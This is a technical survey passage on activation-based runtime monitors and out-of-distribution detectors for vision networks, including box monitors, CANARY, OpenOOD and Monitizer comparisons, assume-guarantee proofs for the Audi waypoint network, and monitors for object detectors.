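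| Test images | Images with an error | Errors that drew a warning | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 21% | 10% |
| Strongest brightness change | 61% | 34% | 25% |
| Strongest blur | 62% | 21% | 40% |
| Strongest noise | 82% | 6% | 46% |

On the original images, the box monitor flagged wrong predictions more than twice as often as right ones. The image-property monitor did little better than chance, flagging 20% of wrong predictions and 19% of right ones. Under strong blur and noise, the box monitor flagged right predictions more often than wrong ones. This is likely because it uses the activations of each detected runway, so it has no input when the network misses the runway.

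The image-property monitor rejected every image with the strongest noise, so it caught all the errors but also rejected the 18% of predictions that were right. On the original images, all three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, only 7 percentage points fewer. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

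### Failure detectors that read activations

Detectors designed specifically to catch errors have also begun to use activations. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, July 2026) describes a small network that uses activations from five depths of a ResNet-50 to predict whether the ResNet-50's answer is wrong. The idea is that activations change more abruptly between layers when the ResNet-50 makes a mistake. On CIFAR-10, this change was only 1.9% larger for wrong predictions than for right ones.

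The detector's average AUROC was 79.0%, but its three training runs gave 50.0%, 90.9% and 96.2%. The softmax baseline reached only 50.5%, which is hard to reconcile with strong softmax results elsewhere. Arunan also says the training and test errors both came from the validation set, but does not make clear that they were different images. The result is too unstable to show that activations reveal errors that softmax misses.

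*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines model scope by the network's internal features instead of by its errors. An input is in scope if its activations contain the meaningful features that the output layers rely on. Such a monitor is meant to reject an image that lacks those features, even if the image looks ordinary and the prediction is confident.

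Shin and Kim (2026) provide the most extensive evidence in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which tests what information in the activations improves on the softmax score. Detectors built for novel images were worse than softmax at finding wrong predictions. When they used distance alone, measuring it within the predicted class instead of across the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with softmax, the gain fell to about 0.2 points, because the softmax score already reflects how clearly the classes are separated.

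What remains useful, they found, is the part of the activation vector outside the main directions of variation. Their detector, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Take the activation vectors of correctly classified training images from the next-to-last layer and remove the 512 main directions.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from what remains of its vector to the 100th nearest training vector of the predicted class.
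3. Convert this distance and the softmax score into percentiles s_r and s_m among correctly classified validation images, with low values for suspicious inputs.
4. Compute w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on validation images.

Suppose w = 0.8 and two inputs both have s_m = 0.5. If their activations give s_r = 0.5 and 0.02, their scores are −0.69 and −1.34. The second input now looks more suspicious, even though the two have the same softmax score.

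CANARY ranked correct predictions above wrong ones at least as well as softmax did in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed test images. The largest gains came on natural changes, such as unusual photographs of known objects. The gains were small where softmax already worked well. For two versions of the same vision transformer, the gain was 0.42 percentage points for the version whose softmax score predicted errors less well and 0.08 for the other.

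## Comparisons with softmax, energy and distance-based detectors

Most detectors of out-of-distribution inputs compute an anomaly score from the network's outputs or from the activations of one layer, and engineers choose the threshold. Unlike box monitors, they don't store a region of accepted activations. Box monitors now have graded scores too, so researchers can compare them with these detectors on the same images by AUROC.

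### The rival scores

The table gives each detector's score, written so that a higher value means a more unusual input. The network has K classes, with outputs z_1 to z_K before softmax. The next-to-last layer has d neurons, and v is its activation vector.

| Detector | Anomaly score | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 − the largest softmax score | none |
| Energy | −ln(e^z_1 + … + e^z_K) | none |
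| Mahalanobis | smallest value over the classes c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c) | K·d + d² |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, minus the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all classes together | one more average and matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from v/‖v‖ to the k-th nearest of m stored training vectors | m·d |
| ReAct | energy after lowering every activation above a limit t to t | 1 |
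| SCALE | energy after multiplying v by e^r, where r = sum of all activations / sum of the largest ones | none |

Softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. The outputs (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) differ by 4 in every position, so both give the first class a softmax score of 0.976. Their energies are −5.02 and −1.02. An energy threshold of −3 would accept the first input and flag the second, which no softmax threshold can do. Energy-based detection assumes that foreign inputs produce lower outputs overall. Energy never differs from the negative of the largest output by more than ln K, where K is the number of classes, so a detector that uses only the largest output gives similar results.

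The Mahalanobis method stores the average vector μ_c of each class and one matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the neurons vary together. Suppose a class has the average (2, 2), and its two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (3, 3) and (3, 1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis scores are 1.05 and 20. A box that allows values from 1 to 3 for each neuron accepts both vectors. The method's weakness is that it assumes every class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread.

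The nearest-neighbour detector makes no such assumption, but it has to store the training vectors. It first scales every vector to length 1, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) become the same point. It therefore ignores the overall strength of the response, which is mostly what energy measures.

ReAct limits the influence of extreme neurons by capping each activation at a threshold t. If a class output adds up three activations of 1, 0.5 and 9, a cap of t = 2 reduces the sum from 10.5 to 3.5. SCALE instead multiplies all activations by exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. For activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with the two largest in the denominator, r is 8/6 and the factor is about 3.8. If the two small activations were zero, r would be 1 and the factor about 2.7. ASH, an earlier method, removes the small activations before rescaling the rest.

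Clipping or pruning can change the predicted class. Liu and colleagues note that engineers can preserve the original prediction by also passing the unedited activations through the remaining layers, but this takes little extra compute only if few layers remain.

### How OpenOOD tests detectors

The OpenOOD benchmark supplies trained networks, so every detector works with the same activations. It uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet-1K classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. Each network classifies its own test images and images from several out-of-distribution (OOD) collections. The benchmark computes an AUROC for each OOD collection and averages the results within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. It also provides separate OOD images for tuning.

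| Known images | Near collections | Far collections |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), Textures, places (Places365) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For ImageNet, the near images show object classes that resemble the known ones. NINCO's makers inspected its images by hand to remove known objects.

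### Graded boxes on the four datasets

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their 2026 box scores with more than 20 detectors. The table shows the AUROC for far images, then near images. The scores in the last two rows count violated bounds, one for the predicted class only and the other for all classes, weighted by softmax.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
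| Softmax | 90.7 / 88.0 | 77.8 / 80.3 | 90.1 / 83.3 | 85.2 / 76.0 |
| Energy | 91.2 / 87.6 | 79.8 / 80.9 | 90.9 / 82.5 | 89.5 / 75.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.7 / 84.2 | 69.4 / 58.7 | 74.7 / 61.9 | 74.3 / 55.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.2 / 89.8 | 82.9 / 80.2 | 88.1 / 82.6 | 86.4 / 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 / 90.6 | 82.4 / 80.2 | 93.2 / 81.6 | 90.2 / 71.1 |
| ViM | 93.5 / 88.7 | 81.7 / 75.0 | 91.3 / 78.7 | 92.7 / 72.1 |
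| ReAct | 90.4 / 87.1 | 80.4 / 80.8 | 92.3 / 81.9 | 93.7 / 77.4 |
| ASH | 78.5 / 75.3 | 80.6 / 78.2 | 93.9 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 78.2 |
| SCALE | 86.4 / 84.8 | 81.4 / 81.0 | 94.0 / 84.8 | 96.5 / 81.4 |
| Boxes, predicted class | 94.5 / 90.7 | 88.0 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 79.9 | 91.8 / 75.5 |
| Boxes, all classes | 94.5 / 90.7 | 88.7 / 80.0 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 95.1 / 78.6 |

On far out-of-distribution images, the all-class boxes outperformed every other method in the table on three of the four datasets, by 5.7 points on CIFAR-100 and about one point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-1K they ranked third, behind SCALE and ASH.

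Boxes compare less well on near images. On CIFAR-10 the boxes and nearest neighbours differed by 0.1 points, less than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100 the boxes fell slightly behind the plain softmax score, and on ImageNet-1K they were 2.8 points behind SCALE. Near images are hard for every detector. With the threshold set to catch 95% of foreign images, the benchmark's current convention, the best detector for CIFAR-100 would still flag 54% of ordinary images, and the best for ImageNet-1K would flag 60%.

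Energy beats softmax on far images for all four datasets, by as much as four points on ImageNet-1K, but it wins on near images only for CIFAR-100. The overall strength of the outputs therefore seems to help mainly when the foreign images look quite different from the training images.

### Rankings on transformers

Replacing the ResNet-50 with a transformer changes the order completely. The table again shows far and near AUROC on ImageNet-1K.

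| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.2 / 76.0 | 86.0 / 73.5 | 86.3 / 76.8 |
| Energy | 89.5 / 75.9 | 79.0 / 62.4 | 81.3 / 73.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3 / 55.4 | 92.6 / 79.0 | 91.5 / 75.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.4 / 77.0 | 92.6 / 80.1 | 92.3 / 78.3 |
| ViM | 92.7 / 72.1 | 92.8 / 77.0 | 93.2 / 75.2 |
| ASH | 95.7 / 78.2 | 51.6 / 53.2 | 44.6 / 46.5 |
| Boxes, all classes | 95.1 / 78.6 | 92.0 / 82.3 | 93.0 / 83.0 |

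On the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, ASH falls from second place to roughly chance. The Mahalanobis method, which is close to chance on near images with the ResNet-50, becomes one of the better detectors. The boxes stay near the top throughout. Their advantage is clearest on near images, where they lead the best rival by 2.2 points on ViT-B/16 and 4.1 on Swin-T. Yahiaoui and colleagues kept the same settings for both transformers. They had no SCALE results for these networks, but Guglielmo and Masana found that SCALE also does badly on ViT-B/16.

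### Memory and time

A single box is compact, but the 2026 detector stores many. For CIFAR-100, it divides each class's 500 training images into 22 clusters, which makes 2,200 boxes. A box has two bounds for each of 3,584 values, so the detector stores about 15.8 million numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector can store the next-to-last layer's 512 activations for all 50,000 training images, which takes 25.6 million. The Mahalanobis method needs about 313,000.

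A box replaces about √n vectors with two, where n is the number of training images in the class, so boxes save more for larger classes. On CIFAR-100, most of the saving disappears because the boxes cover seven times as many values per image.

Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network. At test time, running the network over the whole dataset took 4 seconds, and scoring against only the predicted class's boxes took 0.8 seconds. Scoring against all classes compares each image with 2,200 boxes instead of 22, and the paper doesn't report how long this takes. The extra work matters most on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Engineers could skip classes with softmax scores near zero, because they add little to the total.

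### Monitizer

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune their detector, whereas some competing detectors need out-of-distribution images for tuning. Monitizer, which Azeem and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same procedure to 19 monitors. The user supplies a network and its dataset, and the tool tunes each monitor and tests it on several kinds of unusual input.

| Kind of input | How it arises | Example for a digit classifier |
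|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | altering ordinary images | blurred, rotated or colour-inverted digits |
| Noise | altering ordinary images | digits with random speckles |
| Wrong prediction | altering images to mislead the network | adversarial digits |
| Unseen object | a new class in a similar setting | Japanese characters |
| Unseen environment | a known class in a new setting | photographed house numbers |
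| New world | unrelated images | photographs of animals |

A network trained on CIFAR-10 may correctly recognize a truck in an image from the traffic-sign dataset, and Azeem and colleagues say that such images should not count as out-of-distribution.

The user also chooses an objective, such as catching as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary images. The tool can combine several kinds of input, each with a weight. It can search for settings at random, on a grid or by gradient descent. It tunes on one set of foreign images and tests on another.

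The table gives further results for the four monitors from the test on adversarial digits. Azeem and colleagues had tuned them to catch CIFAR-10 photographs, with the 70% condition. The Gaussian monitor uses ranges around the mean.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary digits | Japanese characters caught | Clothing caught | House numbers caught | CIFAR-10 photographs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
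| Boxes | 9% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 91% | 91% | 93% | 99% |
| Energy | 3% | 31% | 51% | 38% | 17% |
| ODIN | 17% | 15% | 14% | 0% | 2% |

The box monitor warned less often about foreign images than about ordinary digits, so it did worse than a monitor that warned at random. With the settings the search selected, the foreign images evidently produced activations well inside the boxes.

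The Gaussian monitor's large advantage over energy in the table comes mostly from the thresholds that the search happened to choose. The monitor also raised nine times as many false alarms as energy. For Japanese characters, treating each detector's warnings as scores of 1 and 0 gives an AUROC of 81% for the Gaussian monitor and 64% for energy. But energy is a graded score, and its AUROC over all thresholds was 82% on an MNIST network.

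The detection rates are also imprecise. Every rate for a foreign collection is a whole percentage, which suggests that each test used about 100 images. If so, the energy detector's 17% detection rate on photographs has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, based on Azeem and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval.

The tool's main ranking uses AUROC and omits the box monitor, which has no single threshold. The ranking of the other detectors is hard to trust. The Gaussian monitor has an AUROC of 16% on Japanese characters, although the tuned version caught 91% of them with 29% false alarms. Any monitor with those two rates has an AUROC of at least 0.71 × 0.91, or 65%. The tuned settings differ from those in the ranking, but it is more likely that the tool read the Gaussian score in the wrong direction. Several other detectors, including nearest neighbours at 10%, show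 the same pattern. The Mahalanobis method's result again depended on the hardware, at 98% on a graphics card and 53% on an ordinary processor.

On CIFAR-10, the box monitor ran out of memory on a machine with 190 GB. Boxes take up little memory, and the 2026 detector handles larger networks, so the implementation probably caused the failure.

### Architecture and training

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied more directly how much the best detector depends on the network. They tested 22 scores on a VGG-13, an older convolutional network that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. Each network had a separate version for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

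They also replaced the near and far groups with three groups based on measured distance. CLIP, a model that links images and text, turns each image into a vector, and the distance between two collections of vectors determines the group. House numbers fall in the mid-distance group for the CIFAR networks but in the far group for TinyImageNet. The researchers then ranked the detectors in each group and used statistical tests to find which ones they could not distinguish from the best.

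| Foreign images | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, largest output | no single family |
| Mid | CTM (direction relative to class averages), fDBD (distance to decision boundaries), energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide (combines neighbours with energy) | pNML, ViM and its residual part |

The reconstruction error is similar to ViM's residual, and pNML is a score computed from the outputs.

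Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these changes to neural collapse. When a network trains for a long time, the activation vectors of each class tend to cluster around their average, and the output weights line up with those averages. The collapse was much stronger in the VGG-13 than in the fine-tuned transformers. Scores based on class averages and boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger.

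The researchers then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network without using any foreign images. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18s. The gap between the best detector in the shortlist and the best of all 22 was smaller than the gap left by always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice, by 55% for near images, 75% for mid and 80% for far.

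This comparison overstates the predictor's benefit, because its shortlists contain about eight detectors and the calculation counts only the best one, which engineers would still have to identify. For mid-distance images, a random shortlist of the same length reduced the gap from 3.56 to 1.38, and the predictor reduced it to 0.88. At every distance, more than half of the improvement comes from having about eight detectors to choose from. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

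Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best for all 56 networks.

As of 2026, these comparisons show no overall leader. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, SCALE performs best on both near and far images. For transformers, ViM is strongest on far images and the all-class boxes are strongest on near ones. The Mahalanobis method has also become competitive again since researchers began scaling activation vectors to length 1 before applying it. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best detector in 34% of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's cases, compared with 6% for the unscaled version.

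### Why published rankings mislead

Averages over a few datasets hide how much a ranking of detectors depends on each dataset. The table shows the AUROC on far out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-100. The coverage row contains Liu and colleagues' own results for neuron activation coverage.

| Detector | MNIST | House numbers | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 98.2 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 42.3 | 66.0 |
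| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.4 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| Coverage | 93.2 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 73.1 | 87.0 |
| Boxes, all classes | 88.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 88.7 |

The ranking depends on the test collection. The multi-layer Mahalanobis method is first on MNIST but worse than chance on places, where the relative version does better. The boxes have the best average in this table but are not first on most of the collections, and their MNIST figure varied by about three points between training runs.

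The comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues omits the Mahalanobis method with scaled feature vectors and neuron activation coverage, which Liu and colleagues had tested on the same benchmark in 2023. On far out-of-distribution images, coverage reached 94.6% for CIFAR-10, against 94.5% for the all-class boxes. The figures were 87.0% against 88.7% for CIFAR-100 and 95.3% against 95.1% for ImageNet-1K. Including coverage cuts the boxes' lead on CIFAR-100 from 5.7 points to 1.7. Unlike the boxes, however, coverage was tuned using out-of-distribution images.

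Yahiaoui and colleagues copied the results for competing detectors from the benchmark's leaderboard and the original papers, which may have used different networks. Their table gives SCALE an average of 86.4% on the far out-of-distribution datasets for CIFAR-10, but at least 91.7% on each of the three datasets listed separately. For the average to be correct, SCALE would have to score about 60% on the fourth, MNIST. The figures more likely come from two different setups, so SCALE's results on the CIFAR datasets are uncertain.

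Detectors also differ in how many layers they use. On CIFAR, the boxes use the next-to-last layer and two convolutional layers, while nearest neighbours uses only one layer. When the boxes used only the next-to-last layer, they stayed within about one point of nearest neighbours on both CIFAR datasets, for both near and far images. So most of the boxes' advantage on far images comes from the additional layers, and nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis method might also gain from better summaries of those layers.

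Tuning on the test images is harder to detect. AUROC needs no threshold, but it still depends on the layers and features a researcher chose. Yahiaoui and colleagues appear to have compared layers on the benchmark's test collections, because the same figures recur in the final comparison. This probably had little effect on their result, since they kept two convolutional layers for CIFAR although three gave a higher AUROC on far images.

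### Conclusions that hold up

The evidence for box monitors that give only a yes-or-no answer is weak. Their early successes were on small networks. In later tests with a human labeller, the softmax threshold beat them on three of five datasets, and they failed on foreign images in Monitizer. The advantage over softmax that Henzinger and colleagues reported in 2020 therefore does not extend to detectors in general.

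The evidence is stronger for graded boxes over several layers, because they were among the best detectors of far out-of-distribution (OOD) images on five different networks and needed no OOD images for tuning. That result comes from the group that designed the method, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence considerably. On near-OOD images, the boxes' lead with transformers is larger than the differences between most rival methods, but it was measured on only two networks and one in-distribution dataset.

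Simple scores are hard to beat on out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data. In Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison for CIFAR-100, softmax was within about one point of the best detector, GEN, which is also computed from the softmax scores.

None of the three comparisons includes on-off patterns. The main evidence that patterns can compete with softmax and distance-based scores is still the 308 runs by Olber and colleagues. Those runs predate most activation-editing methods and use their own selection of datasets, so nobody can yet place patterns in the 2026 rankings from published figures.

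## Use in safety proofs and in vehicle perception

Each detector in these comparisons accepts a region of activation vectors, and some regions are easier to use in automated proofs than others. A box is a short list of linear inequalities, which verification programs can handle directly, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector's region depends on thousands of stored vectors. Engineers can therefore assume that activations lie in a box when proving that a network never gives certain outputs, a use that AUROC does not measure.

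### A proof in two halves

Such a statement is hard to prove for a camera network from the pixels onwards, because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixel values, and because a verifier would have to follow millions of pixels through many layers. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues avoided both problems by cutting the network at a layer close to the output.

Let f(x) be the activation vector of image x at that layer, g the remaining layers, R the accepted region and U a set of unsafe outputs. The argument has three steps:

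1. Before deployment, a solver shows that g(v) is not in U for any vector v in R.
2. In operation, the monitor checks that f(x) is in R.
3. The output for x is g(f(x)), so it is not in U.

The first step covers every vector in R, including those that no training image produced. The layers before the cut can be of any size and type, because the argument depends only on the vector they compute. Verification researchers call this approach assume-guarantee reasoning.

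Engineers would not need a monitor if they chose R large enough to contain every activation the network can produce. Bound propagation can compute such a region from the set of all possible images. But that set includes images without any texture, and Cheng and colleagues found that the solver's counterexamples were so far from real camera images that experts rejected them. A region built from training data excludes most of these cases, but the proof then holds only while the monitor accepts the input.

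If the region used in a safety proof is too coarse, the solver finds an unsafe vector inside it, so engineers learn of the problem before the car drives. In an ordinary monitor, the same problem may go unnoticed during operation. A region that is too fine makes the proof easier but causes more warnings.

When the monitor warns, the proof no longer applies to that image, though the output may still be safe. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system would drive without a proof for about 36 seconds in every hour, even if nothing unusual happened.

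### When the property refers to the scene

Steering to the left is unsafe only on a road that bends to the right, so the safety property depends on the scene. The solver, however, works only with activation vectors. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a property detector h, a small classifier that takes the activations of the same watched layer as input. People label training images by whether the road bends strongly to the right, and the detector learns to output 1 for those that do. The solver then searches for a vector v in R with h(v) = 1 and g(v) in U.

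In an invented example, a layer has three neurons, v1, v2 and v3, whose values are read before the activation function. In the training data, v1 and v2 range from 1 to 4, v3 ranges from −1 to 1, and v1 − v2 is always between −0.5 and 0.5. The rest of the network computes the steering value y = v1 − v2 + 2·v3, with positive values to the right. A detector reports a right bend if v3 ≥ 0.5. Values of y below −3 mean far left, and values between −0.25 and 0.25 mean straight ahead.

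| Vectors the solver considers | Range of y | Rules out far left | Rules out straight ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| the box | −5 to 5 | no | no |
| the box, with a right bend reported | −2 to 5 | yes | no |
| the box with the bound on v1 − v2, with a right bend reported | 0.5 to 2.5 | yes | yes |

The proof now covers images for which the detector reports a right bend, which may differ from the images that show one. Cheng and colleagues require the detector to be correct on all its training data and assume that it is correct on every other image. No finite test can confirm this assumption, and the monitor doesn't check it, because an image that the detector misclassifies can have a vector well inside R.

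They also consider an imperfect detector. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it, they claim correctness with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's outputs are safe on the training images that the detector misses. If 10% of images show a right bend and the detector misses 2% of those, γ is 0.2% and the claimed probability of correctness is 99.8%. But the proof leaves out 2% of the right-bend images, which are the ones where the property matters. False detections are less serious because they only add vectors that the solver must show to be safe.

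The system could also check the property directly on each image, since it has both the detector's answer and the steering value. This check would catch an unsafe output without any proof, but only when it occurs on the road. With the proof, engineers know in advance that this failure cannot happen on accepted images.

### The Audi network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to the Audi waypoint network, which uses direct perception, meaning that it computes driving information directly from the camera image. The network runs as a hot standby for the usual system, which first identifies objects and lane markings and then plans from them. The training data for the region came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, recorded in varying weather and from different lanes.

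The layers near the output contained only ReLU and batch normalisation, and after training, batch normalisation multiplies each value by a constant and adds another. The solver could therefore treat the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a variable for each ReLU neuron that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Once these variables are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear. In some cases the researchers added the bounds on differences between neighbouring neurons as further conditions.

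Researchers proved, under the monitor's assumption, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault. But a failed proof does not show this, because the unsafe activation vector may lie in a part of the monitor's region that no real image can reach.

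For some properties, the method failed at an earlier step. The detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because a network trained to output waypoints discards information it doesn't need for them, and the monitored layer no longer shows whether a vehicle is there. Moving the cut to an earlier layer might recover the information, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse. The researchers called the evaluation preliminary and did not publish how often the monitor warned, so the share of driving time that the proof covers is unknown.

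### Activation patterns as specifications

On-off patterns can also support proofs. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns whose matching inputs all receive the same label. Each pattern fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. The 2018 monitor also stores patterns for each class, but nobody has proved that every input matching one of them gets that class's label.

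The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2. The first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2). The second computes c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b), and the two class scores are c − d and d − c. If a is on and b is off, then c = 0.5a is positive and d is zero, so the first class always has the higher score. The inputs with this pattern are those with x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

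That region includes (1, −1) but also (0, −1000), no matter how little that input resembles the training data. The proof guarantees that every input in the region gets the same label, but that label may be wrong.

To find patterns, the researchers trained decision trees, which sort inputs by asking one yes-or-no question after another, here whether a given neuron is on. Each path that led to a single label became a candidate for the verifier. When the verifier found a counterexample, they refined the pattern in two stages:

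1. Fix every neuron in the layer on which all the covered inputs agree. This loses none of the recorded inputs.
2. If the proof still fails, fix all neurons in the layer to the values of a single input, which can lose almost all the others.

They tested the method on one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has seven inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turning instructions. The table gives the coverage for "clear of conflict", measured on 384,221 inputs.

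| Pattern | Inputs covered | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One learned pattern at the fifth hidden layer, before refinement | 109,417 | 28.5% |
| 3,600 proved patterns that also fix the earlier layers | 5,532 | 1.4% |

The first figure overstates what a single proof covers if the second refinement stage was necessary. The proof succeeded in under five minutes but needed two refinement steps. The second figure is for proved properties, but each covers only about 1.5 recorded inputs on average. At one minute per proof, running all 3,600 one after another would take 60 hours.

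The researchers also used the same fifth-layer pattern to split difficult proofs into two easier parts. To prove that every input in a region A produces the output B, the verifier can show that every input in A has the pattern and that every input with the pattern produces B. For one property, the two proofs together took 7 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For two other properties, the pattern covered only 69% and 58% of the recorded inputs in A, so the researchers had to split the proofs further.

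The Audi plan uses the same cut but replaces the first of these two proofs with a monitor. With seven numerical inputs, one can write A as a set of inequalities, but nobody can do this for a set of road scenes.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, applied activation patterns to robustness verification. Robustness specifications usually require every image close to a reference image to get the same label. In their tests, the regions that a verifier could prove robust around reference images were too small to include test images. They proposed instead using activation patterns shared by many images of a class, which can cover images far apart in pixel values.

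*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looks for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible, because each neuron left free enlarges the region that a proof covers. A larger region is worse for novelty detection because it accepts more unfamiliar inputs. An engineer may therefore want a pattern with few fixed neurons for the proof and a separate, stricter monitor for novelty detection.

Patterns are also specific to one network, so retraining that network requires new proofs. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications from existing reference algorithms in computer systems, such as those for controlling network congestion. These specifications can carry over to other networks, and experts can check whether they make sense, but driving scenes rarely come with such a reference algorithm.

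### Boxes on object detectors

One image from a car's camera can contain many objects, so a monitor that accepts or rejects the whole image is of limited use. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) puts box monitors on individual detections made by Faster R-CNN. This detector proposes up to 1,000 regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one with two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons.

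The monitor, BAM, records the activation vectors of all sufficiently confident detections in the training data, grouped by predicted class. It splits each class into clusters with a target size, which the researchers varied from 100 to 300 vectors, and builds a box around each cluster. Unlike the 2021 monitor, it does not store separate boxes for wrong decisions. The boxes are then enlarged, taking in the vectors with the smallest exceedance distance first, until the monitor accepts 95% of the detections of known objects.

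BAM was compared with VOS, which retrains the object detector with artificial outliers and models each class as a single bell-shaped cluster. Both methods used networks trained on driving scenes from BDD100K or KITTI. The table gives the share of foreign objects that each method accepted at the 95% setting, with VOS first and BAM second. Lower values are better.

| Training data and network | MS-COCO | OpenImages | Pascal VOC |
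|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | 48.9 / 37.8% | 41.9 / 31.3% | 53.6 / 47.6% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | 37.3 / 23.4% | 21.3 / 8.5% | 45.7 / 32.5% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | 42.9 / 38.9% | 34.2 / 26.7% | 46.8 / 47.7% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | 16.0 / 3.7% | 7.5 / 1.6% | 19.0 / 5.2% |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | 6.1 / 4.2% | 2.4 / 2.5% | 14.5 / 9.0% |
| KITTI, RegNetX | 12.5 / 7.5% | 5.5 / 5.1% | 14.9 / 9.9% |

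BAM was better in 16 of 18 comparisons. The paper reports 14 improvements of more than 10%, which is correct in relative terms, but only seven exceed ten percentage points. The out-of-distribution images are everyday photographs rather than road scenes, so these tests don't show how well BAM would detect an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road.

The 95% setting also allows many false alarms for driving. If an image contains ten ordinary objects and the monitor independently rejects each with 5% probability, it rejects at least one in 40% of such images.

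On KITTI, the monitor raised the average time per detection from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. With 7,000 boxes for cars on BDD100K, it raised the time for an image with 1,000 proposed regions from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds, an increase of 10.5%. Those boxes require about 14 million stored bounds. The monitor still adds much less work than running the network several times for each image, as some other methods do.

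### Label statistics and tracking

BAM can only check objects that the detector has found. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the detector's outputs instead and can also flag an object that disappears.

The first monitor divides the image into 54 regions. For each class and region, it records the smallest and largest size of the labelled objects in the training data. It is a box monitor built from labels instead of activations, with the same one-way guarantee. If the record for cars in a region runs from 2.7 to 2.8 and the detector reports a car of size 3.2 there, the monitor warns about the size. If no training image had a truck in a region and the detector reports one, it warns about the location. In one KITTI scene, the network labelled a traffic light as a van, and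 the monitor warned because the object was smaller than any van recorded in that region.

The record can also cover several frames in a row, so that the monitor warns when an object disappears from a place where no labelled object ever disappeared. An object close to the border of a region could cause false alarms, and one suggested fix is to add the neighbouring regions to the record.

A standard tracker looks for the same class in the next frame, so if the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker treats it as one object leaving and another arriving. The second monitor tracks each object by position, ignoring its class, and then compares the labels. If the tracker's position error never exceeds δ, searching within that distance is guaranteed to find every change of label. A larger δ also brings neighbouring objects into the search, and if one of them has the original class, it can hide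 a real change.

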